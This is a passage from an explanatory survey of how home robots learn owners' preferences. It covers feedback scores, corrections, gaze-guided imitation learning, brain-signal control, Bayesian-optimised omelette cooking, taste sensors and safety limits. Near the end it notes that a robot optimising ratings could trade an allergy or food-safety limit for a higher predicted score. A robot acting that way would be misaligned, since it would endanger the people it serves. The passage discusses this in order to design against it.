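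The instructions described the scores as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. While she stood facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 people gave points to the empty bowl or tray. She had done nothing with either yet, so the points could only mean that she should pick it up. The software treated every score as a judgement of what had just happened, so it learned something different from what people meant.

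People also gave more praise than criticism. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people leaned towards praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped criticizing her because she didn't visibly react.

A robot can allow for an owner's tendency to praise work he doesn't like. Suppose Tom gives a thumbs up to 90% of the jobs he likes and 50% of those he doesn't, and a thumbs down to the rest. If the robot does equal numbers of each, 70% of his ratings will be positive. A thumbs up then raises the probability that he liked a job from 50% to only 64%, but a thumbs down lowers it to 17%. The robot should therefore learn more from each thumbs down than from each thumbs up.

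People also scored Sophie more often as training went on, apparently because they saw that their scores were helping. Many stopped clicking on particular objects after noticing that it made no difference. An owner may similarly stop correcting a robot if it seems to have no effect, and the robot could mistake the silence for satisfaction.

The study is old and its robot was a cartoon in a game, so the exact percentages may not apply to a humanoid in someone's kitchen. Its practical lessons are still sensible, namely that a robot should have separate ways to receive instructions and scores and should react visibly to criticism. Thomaz and colleagues planned to have Sophie undo her last action after a bad score, for example by putting down what she had just picked up.

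Jeon and colleagues add another reason for caution: people score robots relative to what they expect. As the robot improves, Tom may start to give a thumbs down for work he would have praised in its first week. The robot should take this to mean that he expected better, and should not go back to how it worked before.

### Applying a correction too widely or too narrowly

Even if the robot understands a correction, it still has to decide when the correction applies. Suppose Tom sees it loading his painted mug into the dishwasher and says "not in there!" The remark settles where the mug shouldn't go this morning, but the robot could apply it to many other situations:

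| What the robot applies the remark to | What Tom sees in the following weeks |
|---|---|
| This mug, this morning | The mug is in the dishwasher again the next day |
| This mug, always | All is well until he buys a painted bowl |
| Anything hand-painted | The robot keeps the bowl out too, as he would want |
| All mugs | Plain mugs pile up in the sink |
| Everything on the table | The dishwasher stays empty |

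If the robot applies a correction too narrowly, Tom will usually notice because he has to repeat it. ROSETTA makes this mistake when it leaves the old reward almost unchanged. A correction applied too widely can be harder to notice. If Ana tells the robot to slow down near a glass and it then does everything slowly, she may just think the robot is slow.

The owner's choice of words can narrow down which preference the robot should infer. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) gives the example of a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. A system that looked only at the flight might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered to them, so the system should treat their price preference as uncertain. Similarly, Tom's robot would learn more from "not the painted one!" than from "not in there!"

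A reason can also stop a robot from linking a choice to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues used reasons this way, and Tom could add to his correction that hot water ruins the paint. If he doesn't, the robot can tell him the rule it has learned, for example "I'll keep hand-painted things out of the dishwasher." In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey argues that people teach better when they know what the robot has understood, because they can concentrate on what it still gets wrong.

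Until the owner confirms a rule, the robot should compare how much harm each possible mistake would do. Washing a plain bowl by hand wastes a minute, but putting a painted one in the dishwasher could ruin it. The robot should therefore apply a prohibition fairly widely at first, then ask about doubtful cases as they come up. It should interpret a request to do something extra more narrowly. If Ana asks it to throw away a wilted lettuce, it shouldn't clear out the rest of her fridge.

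### When correcting works better than asking first

A robot that doesn't ask beforehand saves its owner a question but may cost her a mistake and a correction. The earlier test for when to ask weighed the time a question takes, *t*, against the chance of a wrong guess, *p*, times its cost, *c*. If each correction also takes *k* seconds, and the robot needs *n* of them before it gets the rule right, going ahead is better when

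*n · p · (c + k) < t*

With the crackers, guessing took an average of 12 seconds of Ana's time, and asking took 15. If telling the robot about a mistake takes her another 5 seconds and one correction is enough, the average for guessing rises to 14 seconds, so the robot should still put the crackers away and let her correct any mistake. If it applies the first correction too narrowly and needs a second, the average rises to 28 seconds, and asking would have been better.

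This works only if the owner notices the mistake and can undo it, which rules out the painted mug and the oak table.

Corrections are particularly useful for preferences that owners discover only by watching the robot. One person who tested ROSETTA told the robot to go slower because it was "stressful to watch". Asking about speed before the first run would probably not have revealed this preference, since few people know how fast a robot arm has to move to make them nervous.

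## Reading gaze and other signals the owner gives unasked

Ana may never tell the robot that its arm makes her nervous, but she might keep glancing at the arm while the robot works. Her glances are an *attention cue*, a sign of what a person is attending to. Attention cues can also make demonstrations more informative, because Ana's gaze suggests which parts of the scene mattered to her as she did the task.

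Suppose Ana puts a new jar of tahini in a gap beside the flour. She may want it with the baking things, or she may have put it there because it fit. The placement alone doesn't show which. If she mostly looked at the flour before putting the jar down, she was probably thinking about baking.

### Training a policy to look where people look

Most recent methods use gaze only during training, so the finished robot doesn't need an eye tracker. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, describe a version from October 2026:

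1. A person steers the robot remotely while watching its camera picture on a screen, and an eye tracker records where they look 300 times a second.
2. Software puts a blurred spot at each point of gaze and adds up the spots over a short period to make a heat map.
3. It divides the map into the patches that the policy uses to process images, and calculates each patch's share of the gaze, *g*.
4. It measures the share of attention, *s*, that the network gives each patch when it reads the instruction.
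5. It trains the network to copy the person's movements, with a penalty for neglecting the patches they looked at.

Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L = L_action + λ · Σ gⱼ log(gⱼ / sⱼ)*

*L_action* is the error in the predicted movements, the sum covers every patch *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A patch the person never looked at adds nothing to the sum. But the network's attention always adds up to 1, so attention to such patches leaves less for the ones the person did look at.

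Here is how the penalty would treat two networks that both predict where Ana put the tahini (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the picture | Ana's gaze | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty, before multiplying by λ | | 0.03 | 1.08 |

Because the networks predict the placement equally well, even a small λ makes training favour network A. If Ana later moves the flour to another shelf, network A is more likely to put the next jar beside it. But even though network A attends to the flour, it may have learned to put jars next to paper bags rather than anything about baking.

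### What the experiments found

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang, Short and Niekum, 2020) had earlier tested this kind of penalty on software that learned 20 Atari games from recordings of people playing. When the software had 15 minutes of play to learn from, adding the penalty to behavioural cloning raised scores in 19 of the games, by 95% on average. With a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the average gain was about 390%, but it varied enormously between games, and five didn't improve.

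Zhang had earlier developed AGIL, which gives the network a second copy of the picture with everything masked except the area around the predicted gaze. With the same 15 minutes of play, AGIL beat cloning by only 10%. Part of AGIL's advantage came from its larger network, since using two unmasked copies also helped. Masking also removes things that a player may be keeping in mind without looking at them.

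One test resembles the tahini problem. The researchers wrote the player's previous move onto each picture, which can lead a network to repeat that move instead of following the game. Average scores fell by 48% without gaze and by 34% with it, so gaze made the network less likely to learn the wrong explanation for the player's moves. But an Atari game has a score that everyone agrees on, so these results don't show that gaze can reveal a personal preference.

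#### Tests on real robots

Pani and colleagues tested the method on physical tasks. Twenty people recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks from homes, kitchens, hospitals, laboratories and sports. The researchers trained π0.5 with and without the gaze penalty, and had a real two-armed robot attempt 18 of the tasks with each version. About half of those 18 were household jobs, such as putting a towel in a basket or turning on a tap.

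Each version tried each task 100 times. In half the attempts, the researchers changed the scene, for example by moving objects or adding distractions. Gaze raised average success from 48.1% to 58.6% and helped on every task. The largest gain was in putting a cup on a plate, from 39% to 64%. Turning on a tap improved only from 23% to 29%, so gaze couldn't make up for a lack of basic skill.

The researchers also replaced people's gaze with other targets on six of the tasks:

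| Where the penalty directed attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.5% |
| Everywhere equally | 49.5% |
| The centre of the picture | 55.5% |
| Where software predicted that people would look | 67.2% |
| Where people actually looked | 73.5% |

The penalty therefore helps only if it points to useful places. It also has to be weak, as the best result used a λ of 0.001. At 0.01 the policy did about as well as with no penalty, and at 10 its success fell to 38.0%. A robot may need information that a person doesn't have to look at, so it should be free to attend to other things.

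Predicted gaze, which needs no eye tracker, gave slightly more than half of the improvement. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, had relied on predicted gaze alone, which raised average success from 82.0% to 90.8% on four sets of simulated tasks. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for putting a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for doing the same with several cups.

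How people record a demonstration also affects where they look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots* (2025) compared gaze from several recording devices in pick-and-place tasks. Gaze from natural behaviour produced the best policy. The worst policy came from a leader-follower set-up, in which a person moves one arm and another arm copies it. Gaze from devices of this kind sometimes made the policy worse than using no gaze, perhaps because people were watching the robot's hand, whose position the robot already tracks, instead of the goal.

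Pani and colleagues' operators also steered the robot remotely, yet their gaze helped it learn. This may be because the penalty was weak and the robot didn't have to predict anyone's gaze while it worked. Even so, an owner who wants the robot to learn from her gaze should probably do the chore with her own hands.

Gaze can also show where one step of a chore ends and the next begins. In *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation*, Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) divide remote-control demonstrations into steps whenever the operator's gaze moves from one landmark to another. The robot can then reuse a step in another task. If Ana looks from the egg box to the bowl and then to the pan, her robot could separate cracking the eggs from pouring them.

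All of these robot tests measured task success, but none checked whether the robot did the chore the way a particular person wanted. In *GazeAct*, the policy learned from 20 operators where people generally look, which helps it find the handle of a cup but not learn where a particular owner wants the cup. To learn that, it would need the owner's own gaze data, and probably far more than the owner would want to record.

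### Why looking isn't the same as liking

People look at things they want to avoid as well as things they want. Saran and Short cite research in which novice drivers became better at anticipating hazards after watching recordings of where experts looked. If a robot assumed that the experts wanted whatever they looked at, it would steer towards the hazards.

Suppose Ana looks at her laptop while carrying a cup of coffee. The robot considers three equally likely explanations: she wants the cup kept away from the laptop, she wants it beside the laptop, or she doesn't care. If she would look at the laptop 80% of the time in each of the first two cases and 20% of the time in the third, her glance changes the probabilities like this:

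| What Ana wants | Before the glance | After the glance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away | 33% | 44% |
| Put the cup beside the laptop | 33% | 44% |
| Doesn't care | 33% | 11% |

The robot has learned that the laptop probably matters, but not whether the cup should go near it. It needs to see where the owner puts the cup, or ask her.

Gaze can still make the rest of the demonstration easier to interpret. In Ana's earlier demonstrations, the distance between the cup and the laptop varied, and the robot couldn't tell whether she didn't care about the distance or hadn't been paying attention. If she looked at the laptop every time, she probably doesn't care. If she never looked at it, the robot should learn less from the distance. This evidence is fairly weak, because she can remember where the laptop is without looking.

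Some glances relate to the robot itself. Newman's 2024 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, examined people's gaze as they steered a robot arm with a joystick in an assisted-eating task. In one pattern, exploration, their eyes moved a lot while the arm hardly moved. During pursuit, their eyes followed the arm. During correction, they glanced back and forth between parts of the scene while the arm was moving.

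A person looking around during exploration may be choosing what to do next, but during pursuit she may only be checking that the arm is going the right way. So Ana's glances at the arm could mean she is nervous, or that she has just bought the robot and enjoys watching it. The robot could slow down and see whether she stops looking, but asking her would be more reliable.

### Learning from ordinary behaviour during a chore

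Newman argues that a robot should learn people's preferences from what they do during a chore, because the answers they give beforehand may not match what they want once it starts.

The thesis applies this idea to setting tables and organising cupboards. A system called DegustaBot receives pictures of a person's past table settings and the order in which the person placed the objects. A vision-language model uses these to choose and arrange objects for the next setting. The person doesn't have to explain the arrangement, but the robot needs a record of earlier meals.

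In the cupboard example, a person hands the robot an object, the robot puts it on the wrong shelf, and the person moves it. The robot infers that this person likes blue objects on the bottom shelf and puts the next blue object there. A large model trained on many people's preferences supplies the starting values for a small linear model, which is updated after each correction. In Newman's tests, the combination performed as well as the large model at the start and adapted as quickly as the small one. Without those starting values, the small model did not catch up within 20 rounds in the longer tests.

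Moving an object is a much clearer signal than looking at it, because the move shows where the person wants the object to go, though several rules may still fit the move. Newman lists testing on a real robot as future work.

#### Asking about belongings as the owner uses them

A robot can also use what it sees to decide what to ask. *EgoAsk*, a system from September 2026, gives the robot the owner's view through a pair of smart glasses. It chooses a question in four steps:

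1. It picks an object in view and looks up household tasks from *BEHAVIOR* in which the robot might handle that object.
2. A language model works out which personal facts would change how the robot does those tasks, such as who owns a cup or what they drink from it.
3. The software removes questions that the owner has already answered or recently skipped.
4. The model scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 for its relevance to what the owner is doing, and from 0 to 2 for its usefulness later. The software multiplies the scores and asks the question with the highest result.

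If Ana is drinking from a cup, a question about what she usually drinks from it might score 2 × 2 = 4. A question about where she keeps the cup might score 1 × 2 = 2, so it can wait until she puts the cup away. A question unrelated to the current activity scores zero, however useful the answer would be. Tom's robot might therefore not ask how to wash the painted mug until it sees him washing up, which could be too late.

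In a simulated home, 18 people tidied three sets of five objects and taught the robot about them in three ways. They rated different kinds of burden from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a greater burden:

| | Person decides what to teach | Robot asks after tidying | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Thinking back to what they were doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
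| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who liked this way best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions helped people decide what to teach. One participant realised only when asked that the robot might need to know what they used a laptop for. When the robot asked during tidying, people also had less need to think back. The evidence that asking during tidying was more disruptive is weaker, since the overall difference in interruption could have been due to chance (p = 0.096). People rated total workload similarly for all three methods.

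After someone answered a question, the robot said it had remembered the information but did not say what it had remembered. One person complained about this, and another wanted a way to pause the questions when busy.

The participants were 19 to 33 years old and had to pretend that the objects were theirs. The study measured how people felt about teaching, not whether the robot gave better help afterwards. *EgoAsk* also doesn't follow the owner's gaze. Among the objects it can track steadily, it picks the one that takes up the largest rectangle in the picture. If Ana is stirring her coffee beside a cereal box, the robot may ask about the cereal. An eye tracker could fix this, and gaze would suit the job because the robot only needs to know which object she means.

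### Choosing with brain signals

Zhang later helped lead the development of NOIR, a Stanford system that lets people operate a robot with brain signals. The user wears electrodes on the scalp, which record the brain's electrical activity, and watches the scene on a screen. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *NOIR*, divide each intention into three parts:

- **What:** objects on the screen flicker at different rates, between 6 and 10 times a second. The user concentrates on one for 10 seconds, and the software looks for a matching rhythm in the activity of the visual part of the brain.
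- **How:** the user imagines moving the left hand, the right hand or the legs, or imagines resting. Each one stands for a skill the robot already has, such as picking up or pushing.
- **Where:** the user moves a cursor to the right spot by imagining more movements.

The software identified the intended object 81% of the time and the skill 42% of the time, each from up to four options, and the cursor direction 74% of the time, from two options. Users could reject a wrong reading by clenching their jaw, which the system detected every time. No task failed because of a misread signal, but checking the readings was slow.

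Three people used NOIR for 15 of its 20 activities, and one person did the other five. The average times for successful attempts, to the nearest minute, were:

| Activity | Minutes | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering a plant | 3 | Sweeping up rubbish | 21 |
| Petting a robot dog | 5 | Setting a table | 21 |
| Throwing away rubbish | 7 | Opening a gift | 24 |
| Covid care | 9 | Grating cheese | 25 |
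| Pouring tea | 14 | Collecting a toy | 25 |
| Wiping up a spill | 15 | Cleaning a book | 28 |
| Playing hockey | 16 | Making a sandwich | 28 |
| Opening a basket | 16 | Cooking pasta | 30 |
| Ironing | 17 | Playing noughts and crosses | 43 |
| Cutting a banana | 18 | Making sukiyaki | 43 |

These times leave out failed attempts. On average, people needed five or six tries to set the table. The user's decisions and the reading of brain signals took up about 80% of the time in most activities, so a faster robot arm would have saved little time.

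To save time, the robot stores a picture of the scene with the object and skill the user picked, then suggests the same pair when it sees a similar scene. In a test with pasta, this cut the time for each choice from 45.7 to 18.1 seconds. The robot also stores the exact spot the user chose, such as a point on a mug's handle, and finds the matching spot on another mug.

*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved how the system reads brain signals. When one person tested the new version on three of the tasks, the average time fell from 14.7 to 8.3 minutes. *NOIR 2.0* then used GPT-4o to predict the person's choices from one demonstration; the original system had needed about 15. Wiping up a spill went from 9.1 minutes to 5.5, but pouring tea went from 8.9 to 12.6. With only one participant, it is hard to tell whether the prediction caused either change.

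NOIR learns to predict what the user will choose next in a familiar task, though that choice may not reflect a preference. Its signals also aren't really unasked, since the user has to give deliberate commands by concentrating on a flickering object or imagining a movement.

### When the extra hardware is worth it

Eye tracking makes most sense for the manufacturer, which can record the gaze of a few dozen operators once, train a policy on the recordings, and sell the robot without an eye tracker. It could also start with predicted gaze and buy the equipment only if measured gaze would improve the policy enough to justify the cost.

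An owner has less to gain from gaze tracking. If Tom wants his mug kept out of the dishwasher, saying so takes a few seconds and is much clearer than glances. Smart glasses might suit someone who already wears them and has many belongings to teach the robot about, as long as everyone in the home accepts being filmed. They would be most useful in the first few weeks, when the robot has the most to learn.

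Brain signals are far too slow for someone who can talk, but they could be valuable for a person who can neither speak nor use their hands, even if making a sandwich takes half an hour. Everyone who tested NOIR and NOIR 2.0 was healthy, so the systems still need testing with such people.

Recording an owner's gaze may also be worthwhile for skills she can show but can't explain. Ana may not know how she decides when to fold an omelette. If an eye tracker shows that she always checks the middle of the pan just before folding, the robot can ask her what she is looking for.

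## Cooking to one person's taste

Cooking is harder to teach than tidying because Ana has to eat her omelette to know whether it's any good, even if an eye tracker shows when she decides to fold it. She can spot a jar that the robot put on the wrong shelf and move it, but if the robot oversalts the eggs, she finds out at the table, when nobody can take the salt out. The robot can check a shelf with its cameras but can't taste an omelette, so it depends on her to tell it how well it did.

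Ingredients also vary from one meal to the next. Sochacki, Abdulali and Iida (2022), in *Mastication-Enhanced Taste-Based Classification of Multi-Ingredient Dishes for Robotic Cooking*, weighed 12 tomatoes of the same grade from the same shop and found an average of 82 g, with a standard deviation of 20 g. Food also shifts as the robot handles it. *Learning a Food World Model That Predicts the Next State* (2026) describes how, on meal assembly lines, each scoop leaves a crater in the pan and food slides into it, so the next scoop meets a different surface. Chef Robotics, the company behind the work, trained a model to predict the weight of each scoop for nine foods.

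### Why copying a cook doesn't copy the flavour

Suppose Ana guides the robot through a scramble of six eggs, three tomatoes and 1.2 g of salt, and the robot learns to repeat her movements perfectly. The eggs weigh 360 g without their shells. If each tomato is one standard deviation lighter than average, the three weigh 188 g. If each is one standard deviation heavier, they weigh 305 g. The share of salt is then

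*1.2 / (360 + 188) ≈ 0.22%* with small tomatoes

*1.2 / (360 + 305) ≈ 0.18%* with large ones

The first scramble is about a fifth saltier, although the robot did the same thing both times. Ana would have tasted the second one and added a pinch of salt. A recording would show her adding it, but not the taste that prompted her to. Similarly, a thicker pan or colder eggs change how long the same omelette needs to cook.

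Trying every version of a recipe would take the robot too long. An omelette recipe with five settings at four levels each has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, which would take nearly three years to try at one a day. *Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization* (2018) avoided the cooking by training software on existing data to predict how people would rate a recipe. The software can suggest a recipe that is good in general, but it needs Ana's ratings to learn what she likes.

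### The Cambridge omelette robot

In *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2020), Junge, Hughes and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried to learn each person's taste from about ten omelettes. They used an industrial robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and ordinary kitchen tools. A person loaded the eggs into a cracker, and the robot did the rest, from cracking them to taking the pan off the hob. Tasters gave each omelette whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for flavour, appearance and texture.

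The robot could vary five settings. To find out which ones mattered, the researchers gave four volunteers an omelette with every setting in the middle of its range, then others with one setting raised to the maximum. The last three columns show how strongly the scores changed, relative to how much each person's scores varied:

| Setting | Range | Flavour | Appearance | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
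| Salt | 0–10 shakes | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Pepper | 0–10 shakes | 5.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Mixing in the pan | 0–10 turns | 5.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Whisking | 0–12 seconds | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Cooking time | 210–510 seconds | 1.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

Junge and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. They treated flavour as depending on salt, pepper and mixing, and appearance and texture as depending on mixing, whisking and cooking time. Each omelette tests one combination from each group, so with four levels per setting, 64 omelettes could cover every combination in both groups. Testing every combination of all five settings would take 1,024. Even 64 omelettes would take about two months at one a day.

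#### Why the ratings drift

More tastings don't always give better data. People get full, and if they come back another day, they have partly forgotten the earlier omelettes. They also rate each omelette against the ones they have eaten before and the range they expect from the robot, which Junge and colleagues call the *grounding problem*. Ana might give her first omelette a 7, then eat two much better ones and realise it deserved a 5. Fumiya Iida, who led the work, said in The Engineer's *robot chef prepares and cooks acceptable omelettes* that people usually give relative judgements of taste and aren't very good at absolute ones.

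#### Choosing which omelettes to cook

The researchers compared two forms of *Bayesian optimization*, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. Both use a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts a score for every possible recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar recipes get similar scores. A common way to measure the similarity of recipes *x* and *x′* is

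*k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)*

where *ℓᵢ* says how far setting *i* can move before it makes a real difference. If *ℓ* is 3 shakes for salt, two omelettes that differ only by 2 shakes have a similarity of 0.80, so a score for one is good evidence about the other. At 6 shakes apart, the similarity falls to 0.14.

The sequential form picks one omelette at a time. After some random omelettes, it cooks the recipe with the highest value of

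*predicted score + κ × uncertainty*

Suppose a recipe close to Ana's favourite has a predicted score of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an untried one has a predicted score of 5 and an uncertainty of 2. With κ at 1, the robot cooks the familiar recipe (7.5 against 7). With κ at 3, it cooks the untried one (11 against 8.5). Each choice depends on the scores so far, so the tasters couldn't change a score after giving it.

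The batch form fixes the omelettes in advance:

1. The software picks ten recipes at random, but keeps them as far apart as possible in each group of settings.
2. The robot cooks all ten, and the taster scores them. She can go back and change any score.
3. The software fits the Gaussian process to the final scores.
4. It finds the recipe with the highest predicted score.
5. The robot cooks that recipe.

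Each person got two final omelettes. The software optimised flavour separately from appearance and texture for the first, and combined all three scores into a single score for the second.

Several people can also share the first ten omelettes. In one experiment, three tasters shared ten, and the robot then made two final ones for each of them, 16 in all. Three separate experiments would have needed 36.

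#### How much the omelettes improved

The robot made 73 omelettes in six experiments, four with the sequential form and two with the batch form. The batch recipes and their scores varied about twice as much as the sequential ones. Towards the end of the sequential experiments, the omelettes were so alike that people's scores for flavour, appearance and texture began to rise and fall together.

Junge and colleagues conclude that the batch form improves food reliably with very few trials. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because they multiplied the difference between the final scores and the average trial score by how much the recipes had varied, so the same gain in points would count about twice as much for the batch form. The final omelettes also only had to score higher than an average that included deliberately extreme recipes, rather than higher than the best omelette the person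 had already eaten.

The study is good evidence that a robot can collect useful ratings this way, but with four tasters per method, it is weak evidence that the predicted recipe is better than repeating a favourite. Iida said the omelettes "tasted great – much better than expected!", according to the University of Cambridge's *A good egg*, though he is not a neutral judge. *Robotic Optimization of Powdered Beverages Leveraging Computer Vision and Bayesian Optimization* (Szymańska and Hughes, 2024), later work with Nestlé Research, applied a similar approach to powdered cappuccino and used a camera to help assess the drink.

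### Giving the robot a sense of taste

In *Closed-Loop Robotic Cooking of Scrambled Eggs with a Salinity-based ‘Taste’ Sensor* (2021), the Cambridge group also gave a robot its own source of feedback, a salt sensor whose readings it used to adjust how it cooked scrambled eggs. The readings showed how salty the eggs were overall and how well the robot had mixed them. A person could specify the result they wanted, and the robot adapted its cooking to match.

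The sensor measures how easily electricity passes through food, which depends on the salt dissolved in it. A single average can be misleading, because a dish with more salt and more tomato may conduct as well as one with less of both. Sochacki and colleagues tried to tell such dishes apart by imitating chewing. A person cooked nine versions of scrambled eggs, each with six eggs, 0, 3 or 6 tomatoes and 0, 1.2 or 2.4 g of salt. The robot then tested each dish in three steps:

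1. It pushed the probe into the food at 324 points across the plate.
2. A mixer ground the food to a pulp, as chewing would.
3. The robot measured the pulp at the same number of points.

The software used four numbers, the average and spread of the readings before and after mixing. Tomato juice made the pulp much more even, so a sharp drop in spread suggested tomato. The robot's F-score was 0.93 with all four numbers and 0.55 with only the pulp's average reading.

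But the researchers cooked each version only once. They trained and tested the software on different random selections of readings from the same nine plates, so the 0.93 shows that the robot can recognise a plate it has already measured. It might not have recognised a second batch made with heavier tomatoes. Heat also affects the readings, so the dish had to cool to room temperature first, and this robot couldn't taste while it cooked.

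In *Classification-Based Evaluation of Multi-Ingredient Dish Using Graphene-Modified Interdigital Electrodes*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) also worked with scrambled eggs and tomato, using more sensitive electrodes to distinguish an unknown dish from a standard one. Their sensor doesn't measure how much of each ingredient is present. It might suit an owner who already has a dish she likes, since the robot could compare the next one with it, but neither sensor can detect whether she will enjoy the food.

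### Asking for ingredients in words

Recent systems have made much more progress with choosing ingredients than with tasting. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to make sandwiches to order. A vision-language model takes the request and camera images and outputs a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", which a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries out. The first model outputs a command again every second, or as soon as the person speaks, so the person can interrupt with "that's all, no more".

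Recordings of robots don't usually include people changing their minds, so the researchers had another model invent remarks. They gave it the robot's camera images and the next command, such as picking up lettuce, and it wrote what a person might have said to prompt that command.

The test covered making sandwiches with up to six ingredients besides bread, clearing tables, and fetching groceries. Each method had 20 attempts per task, and an evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged each command. Hi Robot's commands matched the request and the scene over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, which lost track of what the robot was doing. A VLA without the first model often put in almost every ingredient. When an expert typed the commands instead, the robot worked almost without mistakes, so most errors came from choosing what to do rather than from handling the food.

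Longer recipes also require memory. A robot can't always see whether it has already salted the eggs, and if it forgets, it may salt them twice. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) give a VLA a short written summary of what it has done, which it updates as it works. The VLA also receives several seconds of video for details such as a slipping grip. Together, these let it keep track of tasks for up to 15 minutes, such as making a grilled cheese sandwich.

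Robots still have difficulty with new appliances. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that made a reasonable attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer after a single instruction, but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train a second model to give them in the person's place. Ana could perhaps teach her robot to operate a new appliance this way, but it wouldn't learn how she likes her potatoes cooked.

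A robot can also ask about food before it starts. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the owner within a fixed number of messages and turns the answers into rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold, never hot".

### Why doneness and seasoning are harder

These systems mostly handle preferences about which food to use. The food preferences in Li and colleagues' benchmark are similar: dairy products, sour sauces, sweet drinks, canned food or a double portion. In an example from Physical Intelligence, a request for the memory system specifies the potatoes, milk, butter and masher and where each one is, but not how buttery the mash should be.

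Ana wants butter in her omelette, the cheese added late and the middle soft. The robot can follow the first two preferences with ordinary commands. But it can't work out from "soft" when to stop cooking, or act on "a bit more salt" without knowing how much it used last time. Ana probably couldn't give exact numbers either. The robot can learn from her words which way to change a setting, but it needs her ratings to learn how far to change it.

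Cameras can help with doneness when it shows on the surface. *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring* (Gupta, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for Samsung ovens. The oven photographs the raw food and generates an image of it at each of three stages: barely done, standard and well done. The owner picks one, and the oven stops when the food looks most like that image.

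To judge the likeness, the researchers trained a network on 1,708 cooking sessions covering 30 recipes. For two photographs from the same session, the network learns to give a score of

*1 − (time between them / length of the session)*

Photographs taken 5 minutes apart in a 20-minute session should score 0.75. Gupta and colleagues found that software that directly predicted doneness or the remaining time worked poorly on new food because thickness, moisture and seasoning varied too much.

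A picture works better for Ana than the word "golden", but only for qualities she can see. Two omelettes can look the same but differ in saltiness or in how soft they are inside. A pan is also harder to film than an oven. *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025) found that steam blurred the camera's view, some ingredients changed too little to notice, and models were biased toward how food usually looks. An owner who likes her onions nearly burnt might often have to correct mistakes caused by that bias.

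### Limits that liking can't override

A robot that learns from ratings will look for whatever raises them, so it needs to know which rules aren't a matter of taste:

| Kind of rule | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Ana likes a lot of pepper | Ratings, remarks or a new habit |
| Diet | Tom doesn't eat meat or fish | Only Tom, by saying so |
| Allergy | A guest can't eat peanuts | Only the guest, and never a rating |
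| Food safety | Eggs must reach a safe temperature | The manufacturer, following official advice |

As with broken glasses, a penalty isn't enough to enforce a limit. With a 100-point penalty for serving peanuts, the robot would still use an unlabelled sauce that has a 1% chance of containing them if the sauce raised the predicted rating by 2 points. The robot should instead remove every recipe that breaks a limit, including any with an ingredient it can't identify, and then search the rest for the one with the highest predicted rating.

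*Hi Robot* shows why the limit needs its own check. In one test, someone "allergic to pickles" asked for a vegetarian sandwich. The full system generally left out unwanted ingredients, but a version without the invented remarks sometimes added forbidden ones, such as pickles. Shi and colleagues scored the share of correct commands, so reaching for the pickles would count as just one error, even though that command could matter more than all the others to someone with a real allergy. A separate program should check each ingredient against the list of limits before the robot picks it up, and stop the robot from using a spoon that has touched a forbidden food.

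The list shouldn't depend on the robot's working memory. Torne and colleagues train their system to shorten its summary by dropping details it is unlikely to need. That is sensible for details like the colour of a bowl, but dropping an allergy is dangerous.

Limits still leave plenty of room for taste. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) describes a meal-serving robot whose planner keeps to fixed constraints and adapts only the choices they leave open, such as the dip. In a web study, people significantly preferred its choices to unpersonalised ones after giving feedback on a single meal. For Ana's omelette, the robot could check the middle with a thermometer and rule out any cooking time that leaves the middle below the safe temperature. If she wants a softer omelette than that allows, she could buy pasteurised eggs, but the robot shouldn't lower the limit just because she keeps giving undercooked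 omelettes high scores.

Owners may not want to explain why they need their food prepared a certain way. In interviews for *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), people who might use a mealtime robot wanted to teach it some preferences beforehand, such as how large to cut their food. One of them didn't think it should know about their disabilities. The robot can keep pieces below a maximum size without knowing the medical reason for the limit.

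### A plan for the first ten meals

This constructed example, which nobody has tested, adapts the batch method to Ana's kitchen. It uses pairs of half-size omelettes so that she doesn't have to remember yesterday's breakfast.

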